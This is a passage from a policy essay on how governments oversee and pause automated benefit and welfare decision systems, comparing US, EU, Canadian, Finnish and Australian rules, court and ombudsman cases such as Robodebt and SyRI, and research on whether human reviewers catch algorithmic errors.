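The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a level I rating, with 30 points, to a machine-learning model that helps manage the workload in Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. The model therefore needed no peer review, notice to claimants or direct human involvement. That may be fair for a tool that prioritises claims and doesn't decide them, although people whose claims it places near the back still wait longer for their money.

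The directive's rules on stopping a system are weaker. The assistant deputy minister must monitor the system's results on a schedule, but the 2023 text does not specify an error rate or other event that requires a pause. It did require recovery strategies and continuity plans for higher-impact systems in case they became unavailable. An agency could use the same plans during a pause, but someone would first have to decide to stop a system that was running normally. The directive has no general waiver, so exceptions have to come from an act, a regulation or a cabinet order.

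Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability and improve monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments must now review, approve and update their published assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change.

In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of these amendments, officials proposed adding a requirement that the assistant deputy minister record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. They also proposed that humans be able to override the system at every level, and that the assistant deputy minister approve even level I and II systems. Recording overrides would help most with a fault like the duplicate employer, because the one person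 who could act on all the scattered cases would see them together.

### Finland's deployment decision

In 2019 Maija Sakslin, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman in Finland, criticised the tax administration for automating decisions without a clear legal basis and without making clear which officials were responsible for them. This was a constitutional problem because section 118 of Finland's constitution makes public servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions, and allows a person whose rights they violate to seek their punishment and damages. If no official made the decision, it is hard to know whom to hold responsible.

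The law that Finland passed in response took effect in May 2023. An authority may fully automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already made that judgement. The program must follow rules that people wrote in advance based on applicable law, so a machine-learning model can't make the decision on its own. Finland regulates the fixed-rule systems that the American and European rules leave out.

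Before an authority starts using such a process, it must make a formal deployment decision that sets out what it is automating, the legal basis for it and who is responsible. The authority publishes this decision, except for anything confidential. It then has to monitor the quality of the process and deal with errors. People who receive an automated decision must generally be able to ask a human to reconsider it, free of charge.

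Robodebt would have been hard to approve under these requirements. Someone would have had to write down that the program would divide a year's income by 26, cite the section of the Social Security Act that allowed this, and take responsibility for it. An official who wanted to hide the averaging could still have written something vague. But a false statement in a formal decision is riskier for its author than an omission from a Cabinet proposal, and welfare lawyers could have challenged the published legal basis before the first letters went out.

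Finland's law has no waiver for individual agencies, so an agency would need separate legislation to go beyond these limits. Like Canada's directive, the law doesn't set a numerical threshold for stopping the system.

| | United States | European Union | Canada | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named | Chief AI Officer, and a person who accepts the risk | Overseers with competence and authority, not necessarily senior | Assistant deputy minister for the program | Those responsible under the deployment decision |
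| What triggers a stop | Failure to follow minimum practices, or poor performance | Reason to think there may be a risk to health, safety or rights | No fixed trigger | No fixed threshold, but a duty to deal with errors |
| Who can grant an exception | Chief AI Officer | National regulator, in exceptional cases | Legislature or cabinet | Legislature |
| What the agency publishes | AI inventory, waivers and determinations | Database entry and summary of rights assessment | Impact assessment | Deployment decision |
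| Fixed-rule systems | Excluded | Excluded | Included | Included |

### Whether a name changes anything

Sceptics argue that an official can sign a form without understanding the system, and this often happens. An assistant deputy minister may run several large programs and know nothing about statistics. The head of the department that ran Robodebt may not have known that it was unlawful.

Officials rarely need to read the code. Anyone who knows basic arithmetic can understand what was wrong with averaging. Officials need a short description of each rule, its legal basis and a regular count of errors. With a learned model, they also need someone independent to explain its failures, because they can't find the faulty line themselves. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* points out that people have trouble finding errors and correcting them in time when they can't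 trace how a system reached its results. Even an expert official will have that trouble without good records.

A more serious problem is that the named official is often in charge of the project. M-25-21 makes the Chief AI Officer responsible for promoting AI, overseeing compliance and granting waivers. MeriTalk quotes a government fact sheet that describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The official who accepts the risk may also run the program that depends on the AI. In Canada, the assistant deputy minister answers for both the program and the automated system it uses.

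The reason for this arrangement is that the owner knows the program, controls its staff and can organise manual decisions. But to pause the system, the owner has to admit that the project has failed, perhaps after promising savings. A pause also produces a visible queue, while the people harmed by a faulty system may not know about each other. An ambitious official can easily come to believe that the next software update will fix the system.

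A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in its AI policy, including the prohibitions, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected, "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He pointed out that the officer needs no independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices, doesn't have to tell Congress or the public, and can leave a waiver in place indefinitely.

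That may overstate the officer's freedom over benefit systems. Waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so any waiver of the minimum practices for high-impact AI should still have to be recertified annually and published under M-25-21. Other agencies have been more restrained. The National Archives, for example, allows its Chief AI Officer to grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

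The strongest part of the objection is that M-25-21 contains no penalty for an official who misses the deadline. It also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue simply because an agency ignored it. Agencies had treated a similar deadline loosely the year before. They were supposed to publish compliance plans by 30 September 2025, but FedScoop could find only about 20 when it reported on them.

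Other countries have more sanctions on paper. Under the 2023 version of Canada's directive, the Treasury Board could respond to a breach with any measure that financial administration law allows, and the government's general compliance framework includes consequences for individuals. These measures are discretionary, and the official can't know in advance what the penalty for a breach will be. The EU's AI Act provides for large fines, but each member state decides how far they apply to public bodies. A fine on a benefits agency also comes out of public money and may not affect the official.

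Finland threatens officials with punishment most directly, because an official who breaches a duty, even negligently, can be guilty of a crime unless the breach is minor. This gives the person named in a deployment decision a good reason to check the law first. Later, the same threat could discourage that person from pausing the system, because pausing it is an admission that something has gone wrong, and an official who fears prosecution may prefer to fix the problem quietly. A sensible rule would punish officials for ignoring or concealing a warning, and treat leniently those who promptly stop a system and report the fault.

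### Separate roles and published limits

The conflict of interest is easier to reduce if one official runs the system and another can stop it. The second could be the agency's chief legal officer or head of audit, as long as that person reports to the agency head and not to the program's manager. M-25-21 goes partway by requiring a reviewer who had no part in developing the AI to examine the impact assessment and pass any concerns to the person accepting the risk. But that person can go ahead anyway. NASA hadn't finished this review and the Department of Energy had waived it, so agencies don't seem to treat it as essential.

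A head of audit outside the program may stop a system too readily because they don't have to deal with the resulting queue. For software that cuts payments, this risk is tolerable, and either the head of audit or the program's manager should be able to order a pause alone. Both should have to agree before it restarts. For software that approves claims, a mistaken pause hurts claimants immediately, so the head of audit should normally have to confirm with the program's manager that staff are ready to take over before pausing it.

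Agencies can also decide before launch what will make them stop the system, and publish that decision. For example, an agency could have experienced staff recheck 400 randomly chosen cuts every month, and commit to pausing all cuts within two working days if 12 or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1 percent, staff will find about four errors in a typical month, and the chance of a false alarm is less than one in a thousand. If the true rate is 5 percent, they will find about 20, and will reach the limit about 98 percent of the time. The official can then order a pause without having to accuse colleagues of failure, and would break a public promise by not doing so.

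This limit would miss some important faults. The duplicate-employer error affects only 1 percent of claimants, so it might never produce 12 errors in a month. The agency could add a second limit for errors with the same cause, such as five confirmed cases from complaints, overrides or random checks. If that limit is reached, the agency should pause at least the part of the program responsible.

A random check also can't detect an unlawful rule if the checkers apply the same rule. They would have recalculated Tom's debt by averaging and marked it correct. The agency therefore needs a trigger that doesn't depend on counting errors, such as a written warning from one of its own lawyers that a rule may be unlawful. The responsible official could then have 14 days to pause the rule or obtain an independent opinion, and would have to record the reasons for continuing. Nobody had to do any of this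 when lawyers warned about Robodebt and the Dutch benefits.

Managers may try to get around published limits by setting them too high, defining "error" narrowly, or waiting for the twelfth mistake when the first already shows that the rule is broken. An outside body should therefore approve the definitions, and officials should remain free to stop a system before it reaches the limit. Publishing the limit shouldn't help people commit fraud, because it reveals how many mistakes the agency will tolerate but not how the program selects cases.

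An agency will struggle to honour even a well-designed limit if it has no one left to make decisions by hand. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the American agriculture department described keeping a human involved in AI after cuts as "untenable". That department also funds food assistance for people on low incomes. An agency that gives an official the power to stop its system should therefore set a minimum number of trained staff for manual decisions, and treat a fall below that number as a reason not to automate more of the work.

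## The view that courts and watchdogs should be able to stop it

An official inside an agency who can stop an automated system still answers to people who want it to keep running, so some people want courts, regulators and other outside bodies to have that power as well.

Suppose a department has promised A$50 million a year in savings from a program that finds overpayments, and its lawyers think there is a one in five chance that the program is unlawful. Pausing for six months to settle the question would cost A$25 million of those savings, and the department would have to explain the gap in this year's budget. If it carries on, it will probably keep the money. If a court rules against it in four years, the minister and managers responsible may have left their jobs, and people will have been paying debts they did not owe. A judge or an ombudsman has no savings target to meet and can consider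 only whether the debts are lawful.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, traces this pressure to the way Australia makes its budget. Cabinet tells departments to find savings. The department that paid benefits couldn't change welfare policy, which belonged to another department, so its main options were cheaper service and tougher compliance, and Robodebt offered both. Terry Carney, a law professor, also sat on the tribunal that heard benefit disputes, where he ruled against several Robodebt debts in 2017.

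### What each body can order

A court usually decides only whether an agency acted lawfully, not whether it made a good decision. It can quash an unlawful decision, which removes its legal effect and normally means the agency must decide again. It can grant an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop doing it, and an official who disobeys risks punishment for contempt. An injunction is the closest a court comes to a system pause, and a judge can grant a temporary one before deciding the case. A court can also make a declaration, a formal statement of the legal position that doesn't order anyone to do anything but that governments normally respect. The orders in Deanna Amato's case concerned only her own debt, yet the government stopped relying on averages alone in everyone's case.

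A tribunal can go further than a court by replacing the decision with its own, but only for the person who applied. It could restore Noreen's $200 a fortnight while the program kept running.

An ombudsman can demand documents, question officials and publish the findings, but can only recommend a remedy. The Australian health department, for example, merely noted the Ombudsman's call for an override in aged care. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes a proposal to give his investigators remote access to agencies' computers. In 2025, Parliament passed a law that expanded his access to records and required agency staff to assist him. Carney doubts this will be enough. The Ombudsman already had strong powers during Robodebt but did not use them, and he kept doubts about the scheme's legality out of his reports.

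Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection regulators in the EU ban an organisation from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently, and a benefit program can't run without personal data. This power covers fixed-rule software as well as machine-learning models. In August 2020 Austria's regulator ordered the public employment service to stop using an algorithm that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work, before the service had introduced it nationwide. A court overturned the order that December, and in 2023 a higher court set aside that ruling and sent the case back. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million only in December 2021, after the government had resigned over the affair.

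The EU's AI Act will let national regulators restrict or withdraw high-risk systems that break its rules, but this power won't cover benefit systems until December 2027. Several British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but no single body coordinates them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that these gaps will leave some people without redress. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

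In February 2026, Britain switched from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards", as Erskine-Fox puts it in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The change also gives regulators fewer grounds to object. A regulator could previously stop a fully automated decision because no exception applied, but now it will usually have to show that a safeguard is missing.

A parliament has the widest power, because it can repeal the law behind a system or ban a method. But the government usually controls the lower house, where the Australian Senate's bill on aged care overrides stalled. Parliamentary committees looked into Robodebt while it was running, but Carney says they lacked the staff and expert submissions needed to find the legal flaw.

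### What courts have done

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients in New York City challenged a procedure that let officials stop their payments before holding a full hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the constitutional right to due process entitled them to a hearing before the payments stopped. The agency must give its reasons in advance. Recipients can appear in person, present evidence and question witnesses against them, and an impartial official must decide based on what emerges at the hearing. The court reasoned that people who lose welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while they prove the mistake.

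*Goldberg* in effect allows a recipient to pause a cut to their own payment. Under a similar rule, Noreen could have asked for a hearing and kept her $200 until someone looked at her payslip, but the program would have continued cutting payments to people who didn't ask. The Supreme Court limited this protection in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which held that the government could cut disability insurance payments before holding a hearing, partly because that benefit doesn't depend on financial need. Regulations for Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, also let a state refuse a hearing if the only issue is a change in the law that automatically affects a whole group.

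A right to a hearing helps only if the agency respects it. In *Cahoo*, the lawsuit over MiDAS, an appeals court let the due process case go ahead in 2019. The claimants said that, almost half a century after *Goldberg*, Michigan had taken their money without proper notice or a real chance to answer.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, several recipients sued the head of Idaho's health department in 2012 over the formula that the state's Medicaid programme used to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Some budgets had fallen sharply in 2011, and the state had refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The judge temporarily blocked the cuts, and in 2015 an appeals court upheld an injunction that protected a whole class of recipients until Idaho properly explained the reductions. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula violated due process because the state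 had built it on badly flawed data and its results were arbitrary. According to the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, which represented the recipients, officials had thrown out about two-thirds of the historical records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. In a 2017 settlement covering about 4,000 people, Idaho agreed to develop a new method.

Class actions have since become more important. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about citizenship, the US Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone when only a few people have sued, and that an injunction should go no further than the plaintiffs need. A single claimant who proves that a benefit formula is unlawful may therefore be able to stop it only for herself, unless a judge lets her represent the others in a class action.

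The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI), which was separate from the childcare benefit model, combined records on matters such as work, benefits, taxes and housing, and flagged people for possible fraud. Officials used it mostly in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued, and didn't need to find a victim to do so. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state hadn't disclosed how the risk model worked, so neither the people it flagged nor the judges could check it, and the court found the safeguards too weak for such a large intrusion. It declared the law non-binding, which left SyRI without a legal basis, and the government didn't appeal. Parliament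 later passed a broader data-sharing law that critics nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### Why 210 tribunal rulings did not stop Robodebt

Carney counts around 210 decisions against Robodebt by the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard benefit disputes, but none of them stopped the scheme.

Each ruling settled only one person's debt. The tribunal heard first-level cases in private and did not publish its reasons, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn about the rulings. If the department had appealed, the second level would have heard the case in public and published a ruling that would have been much harder to confine to one person. The department appealed none of these decisions. According to Carney, the royal commission found that it deliberately chose not to appeal, to avoid a ruling that would have brought down the whole scheme.

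The department also made the tribunal hard to reach. People can apply only after the agency has made a formal decision, and Carney says that staff delayed making one or refused to. Applicants then had to go through two internal reviews, although the law required only one. An estimated one in 2,000 robodebts reached the tribunal, which implies about 400 of the 794,000. The department could have lost all of those cases and still kept 99.95 percent of the debts. Nobody had labelled the robodebt cases, so to make the estimate, staff had to search the files by hand for suspiciously steady runs of fortnightly earnings.

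The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old body in October 2024, with new powers meant to prevent a repeat. It can publish anonymised reasons for important rulings. Its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems in its cases, and can refer those problems to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. The agency concerned then has three months to report what it has done, but nothing compels it to fix the problem. Second-level hearings on benefits are no longer public, as they were under the old tribunal. The new tribunal finalised 4,358 social security cases in its first eight and a half months. By the end of July 2025 it had published 104 social security decisions.

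Some automated steps can't be reviewed, because Australian courts have generally held since 1990 that people can challenge only a final decision. Carney's example is the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a decades-old statistical model that sorts unemployed people into different levels of help. The result affects what they must do to keep their payments, but they can't appeal against it. Carney would allow them to appeal, but he wouldn't allow appeals by people whom a program selects for a fraud check, because human investigators also have to choose where to look first.

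### The apportionment case

The new powers had their first test in a dispute about how the government's computers counted wages. Suppose Mei's pay fortnight overlaps two benefit fortnights by a week each, and she earns A$1,000, all in the second week. The computer spreads the money evenly, so it assigns A$500 to each benefit fortnight when the whole amount belongs in the second. Under Noreen's rule, this cuts Mei's benefit by A$350 instead of A$425, so she receives A$75 too much. In other cases people receive too little. Carney puts the number of incorrect payments at 100,000 or more.

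In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal ruled against the way the department had apportioned one person's income. This time the department was fairly quick to stop recovering the affected debts. That December the new tribunal's president referred income apportionment to the Administrative Review Council as its first systemic issue. The council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry.

The courts took longer and reached a different answer. A recipient named Chaplin lost in the Federal Court in 2025 and again in the High Court in 2026. The High Court held that if officials know when a person received income but can't establish when the person earned it, they should count it in the fortnight it arrived. By then Parliament had passed a law validating apportionment for past years and setting up a compensation scheme. Outside bodies did get the department to pause in this case, which they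 had failed to do for years under Robodebt. But a government with enough votes in parliament can make an unlawful calculation lawful retrospectively.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

The two royal commission recommendations that the Ombudsman later cited in his aged care report apply to automation across the federal government. In Recommendation 17.1, the commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts. In Recommendation 17.2, it asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power "to monitor and audit" automated decisions, including their technical quality, fairness and ease of use.

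An auditor with these powers could have told the public that Robodebt was averaging people's income, but could not have ordered the department to stop, a power the commission didn't recommend.

In November 2023 the government accepted both recommendations, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* shows that this committed it to little, because the commission had only asked it to consider a law and a body.

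A year later the Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper. Officials spoke to 46 organisations and received more than 40 formal submissions. Carney credits the paper with recognising that the legal meaning of "decision" is too narrow, but says it left out monitoring and enforcement entirely. He also objects to its question about how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive business information, because the commission had recommended open algorithms without that exception.

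The government returned to the subject in July 2026, when it asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making. It described the aim as "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making", according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Carney thinks the announcement has too little detail to justify optimism. By then the government had dropped its plan for a separate AI law, and he considers the enforcement powers of its new AI Safety Institute unclear.

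### Kate Chaney's bill

The bill that Kate Chaney introduced in September 2026 to restrict automated discretion would also implement both recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). It would cover fixed-rule software, which the government's current responsible AI policy does not. In the policy paper behind the bill, *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, Chaney (2026) points out that the government's AI policy would not have covered Robodebt or the aged care tool.

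The bill requires agencies to ensure a human can override the result wherever automation is high-risk. Chaney's paper adds that someone should have to check such decisions, and should be able to modify them. It suggests that high-risk uses could include cancelling a benefit, deciding complex cases and running a system with very little human oversight. A tool that sets funding for home care would probably qualify, so someone would have the power to raise Marjorie's level. According to OPAX, the bill also requires agencies to assess the risks before they automate anything it covers, and to give the people affected a meaningful explanation.

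The provisions on review are harder to judge. Chaney's paper calls for a quick internal review of high-risk decisions, and says the present wait of up to 90 days is too long when someone's life may depend on the answer. It also proposes letting an outside tribunal decide the case by hand, not just order the agency to run the tool again. That would solve the problem of Daniel, who can now win his review and still get the same 20 hours of support. OPAX says only that the bill "preserves avenues for reviewing decisions", which sounds weaker. If the disability law stops the tribunal from changing Daniel's budget, preserving that avenue won't get him the other ten hours. Kate Chaney MP's announcement of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), promises "a fast, genuine right to review", so she evidently intends something stronger.

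The Ombudsman would review and audit automated systems and oversee a public register of them. OPAX doesn't list any power to order a pause. The bill would therefore give officials more control over individual results and the public more information, but leave the decision to stop a system with the agency, the courts or parliament.

Chaney would put the strongest safeguards on high-risk uses, and her paper accepts that some low-risk ones may not need review rights at all. Carney's work suggests this is another weakness. An agency could easily judge an error like Mei's A$75 to be low-risk, yet errors of that size built up over years and across a very large number of people. Carney would drop risk categories for welfare and regulate systems according to the harm they do. This would cover more systems, but a regulator that waits for evidence of harm may act too late, so some assessment in advance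 still seems necessary.

The government is unlikely to support the bill, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). More than three years after the royal commission reported, a spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said her department was still consulting so that its own framework would be "appropriate, effective, and durable".

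### Delay, cost and expertise

Critics of outside control argue, with good reason, that it comes too late. Robodebt sent out 20,000 letters a week at its height. At that rate, about 520,000 more would have gone out during a six-month watchdog investigation. The Idaho plaintiffs waited four years for a ruling on the formula.

But a system can be stopped before a final ruling. The Idaho judge protected people's budgets while the case continued, and Amato's case ended averaging less than a year after she sued. Carney also recalls a 1977 challenge to the refusal of unemployment payments to school leavers, which reached a High Court ruling within months. Much of the delay in Robodebt came before the question reached a judge, because the department avoided appeals and reduced Masterton's debt to zero when she sued. An ombudsman who could order a short pause in adverse decisions, perhaps 28 days,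 could prevent more harm while a court considered whether to extend the pause. The court would protect the agency if the ombudsman acted on weak evidence.

Few people will pay a lawyer thousands of dollars to contest a debt of A$2,754, so test cases depend on legal aid and charities. Carney warns that nothing in Australian law guarantees money for such cases, or prevents a future government from telling legal aid bodies not to bring them. A ruling can also be expensive for the state. Britain's main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, counts wages in the month a person receives them, so someone whose employer pays early can seem to have earned double one month and nothing the next. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational not to fix this for people on monthly pay, and ministers changed the rules. The following year the court ruled for the government in the case of a woman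 paid every four weeks. Carney says the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much. This gives agencies a poor incentive, because that argument gets stronger as they automate a bad rule more thoroughly.

Judges and ombudsmen also tend to know little about software. This mattered less in these cases, because averaging was simple arithmetic and the Idaho judge could rely on expert evidence about the data. Secrecy was a greater obstacle, and even Peter Hanks, the experienced barrister who acted in the Federal Court challenges to Robodebt, didn't know in detail how it worked.

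Agencies could remove much of that obstacle by publishing their rules. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy policies will have to disclose the kinds of decisions that computer programs make with personal information. Carney thinks this may reveal that an agency uses automation, but not how the program works. The government has also rejected the royal commission's proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so it could still keep the details of a new scheme secret in those documents. Chaney would allow limited exceptions for commercial secrets and for rules that people could exploit, but Carney would allow none in welfare. He says that if a supplier refuses to disclose its algorithm, the government should build its own, even if that costs more.

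A duty to report errors would help with faults that nobody can see in the published rules. Suppose an agency had to tell the Ombudsman within two weeks whenever it confirmed that one fault had affected more than 100 people. The Ombudsman would hear about the duplicate employers from the agency, instead of waiting for enough of the 3,000 claimants to complain. The duty wouldn't have exposed averaging, because the department didn't regard it as an error. Outsiders could have found that problem only by comparing the rule with the law.

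## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

People who want caseworkers to be able to override automated decisions assume that caseworkers can usually tell wrong results from right ones. Supporters of uniform rules doubt this, as do many people who would rather let a senior official or a court stop the whole system. Researchers can test the assumption by counting how often people change wrong results and how often they change right ones.

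### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers can fail by leaving a wrong result alone or by changing a correct one. Let *e* be the share of the system's results that are wrong, *d* the share of those wrong results that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct results that they wrongly change. Review reduces the number of errors only if

d × e > f × (1 − e)

The left side is the share of all cases in which reviewers remove an error, and the right side is the share in which they add one.

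Suppose a program decides 10,000 cases and gets 5 percent of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 30 percent of errors fix 150 of the 500 wrong results. If they also wrongly change 3 percent of the 9,500 correct results, they add 285 errors, and the total rises from 500 to 635. Although these reviewers are ten times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one, they add more errors than they fix because there are 19 correct results for every wrong one.

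If the same reviewers check a program that is wrong 30 percent of the time, they fix 900 of its 3,000 errors and add only 210 new ones, which leaves 2,310.

This test is therefore harder to pass when the software is more accurate. These reviewers correct as many errors as they introduce when the program is wrong in about 9 percent of cases, which is *f* divided by the sum of *d* and *f*. If programmers cut the error rate from 30 percent to 5 percent, the same reviewers, performing no worse than before, go from reducing the total number of errors to increasing it.

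An agency can avoid this problem by sending reviewers the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 5 percent of all results are wrong, but 30 percent of disputed results are. The same reviewers would do harm if they checked every result but help if they checked only the disputed ones.

The formula also gives every error equal weight, which few people would accept. If the 10,000 decisions are all cuts to benefits, the reviewers reverse 150 wrongful cuts but also let 285 people keep money they aren't entitled to. Anyone who thinks a wrongful cut is at least twice as bad as an overpayment should favor the review. If the decisions are all grants, the same reviewers stop 150 overpayments but turn away 285 people who qualify. The case for human review is therefore stronger for cuts than for grants.

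### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, and it lowers *d*. An official might suspend a payment because of a high fraud score, even though a payslip in the file explains the discrepancy, or overlook an obvious problem because the software didn't flag it. Researchers first studied this bias closely in airline cockpits. They have also found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, which raises *f*. People who have seen a program make mistakes ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are.

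The best-known case against relying on reviewers is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green concluded that the vast majority of the research showed people could not protect the public from an algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility as policies expected. He also argued that these policies make things worse by creating "a false sense of security". Because a caseworker will check the results, an agency may buy a program it would otherwise have rejected. If the program then harms people, the agency and the supplier can blame the caseworker. Green wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

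Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from a computer fault in Pennsylvania. In August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving its child-welfare hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. A machine-learning model based the score on government records, estimating how likely a child was to be removed from home or to be the subject of another call. If any child's score for removal was 18 or higher, the system labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

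The county later discovered that some of its database queries had been wrongly returning zeros, so staff had seen the wrong score for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores to see how staff had responded to the wrong ones, a test that would be unethical to run on children deliberately. It analysed 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, including calls from before the tool was introduced.

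Hotline staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second, which suggests hotline staff had recognised real problems. This isn't conclusive, because the social workers' decisions are also human judgements.

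Staff did less well when the system overstated the risk. They declined to investigate 43 percent of the calls that it had wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 34 percent of all calls with that label. Most of these refusals were probably not corrections. For most of them to be corrections, at least about 400 of every 1,000 labels would have to be false, and De-Arteaga and colleagues report that the scores were usually right or close to it.

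By that count, the staff may have added more errors than they removed. But the count is probably too harsh. The researchers called a score wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced, which doesn't measure whether the model was right. Even a correctly calculated high score doesn't prove that a child is in danger, and staff could have had a good reason to decline the call, for instance because the county had just investigated the family. It is easier to measure *f* for a decision like Noreen's, because a payslip shows whether the decision was correct.

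A European experiment was less encouraging. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist biased advice. In February 2023 they had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a small loan to repay. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left both out.

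That summer, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one person from each pair. They earned more if the person they chose had performed well. A third had no advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic one. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't help much. Professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Professionals without advice tended to favour women, but those advised by the generic models favoured men. The fair models removed the difference between men and women but didn't reduce bias based on nationality.

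Yet even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always taking the advice, and as a group they earned no more than professionals who received no advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. A reviewer who rejects 45 percent of results, whether they are right or wrong, has a *d* and an *f* of 45 percent and will reduce errors only if the system is wrong more than half the time.

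People can ignore much of a model's advice and still absorb its bias. If the model pushes every choice slightly towards men, it will change the overall result even if people often disagree with it, and no single choice needs to look unfair. A caseworker who opens one file can discover that the program counted an employer twice, but can't see from that file that the program refuses women more often than men with similar records. Someone has to compare thousands of decisions to find that kind of fault, and then needs the power to stop or change the program. For discrimination, at least, this supports relying more on pausing the system than on overriding individual cases.

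The experiment is weaker evidence of how well caseworkers catch factual errors. The professionals were choosing between strangers for a few euros, and could not check files or call employers. The hotline staff had the caller's account and the family's records.

Both sets of data come from before 2024 and concern tools that produce a score or a grade. A language model can instead give a reviewer several paragraphs of fluent reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought more information about how the scoring tool reached its score might have helped hotline staff spot the fault, but might also have discouraged them from looking at the original records. The hotline staff's results may not carry over to an agency that buys a language model.

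### Why Polish clerks rarely disagreed

In 2014 Poland introduced a scoring system for unemployed people at its nearly 350 local job centres. It used 24 pieces of information and fixed scoring rules to put each person into one of three groups. About two-thirds of people went into the second group, which could apply for the widest range of help. Around 30 percent went into the third, which in practice received little. The government meant the score as advice, and clerks could reject it.

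According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that clerks overrode just under 1% of results. They mostly lacked time to consider cases in detail, but also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

Reviewers can't correct more errors through overrides than the number of results they change. If clerks change 1 percent of results, they can correct at most a fifth of the errors when 5 percent of results are wrong, and at most a twentieth when 20 percent are wrong. Nobody knows how many of the Polish results were wrong, but the low override rate is unlikely to mean that clerks were satisfied with the scoring. In a government evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres said the scoring was useless in their daily work, and 80 percent said the system should change. The government decided to abolish the system after the Constitutional Court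 ruled against it in 2018.

Clerks also had more influence than the rate suggests. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that some worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They could do this during the scoring interview. For example, clerks asked what was stopping someone from returning to work and had to match the answer to one of 22 options, and a different choice could change the score. Australia's aged care assessors have similar discretion.

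A workaround can help the person at the desk, but it leaves no pattern of overrides for managers to notice, so the scoring rule will seem, from the records, to be working well.

*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that researchers have focused too much on automation bias, the mental habits that make people rely on computers. It identifies four sets of influences on how staff oversee a program: policy, their organisation, their professional role, and the technology. This explanation is more hopeful than automation bias alone, because an agency can change a clerk's workload more easily than human psychology.

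### What reviewers need

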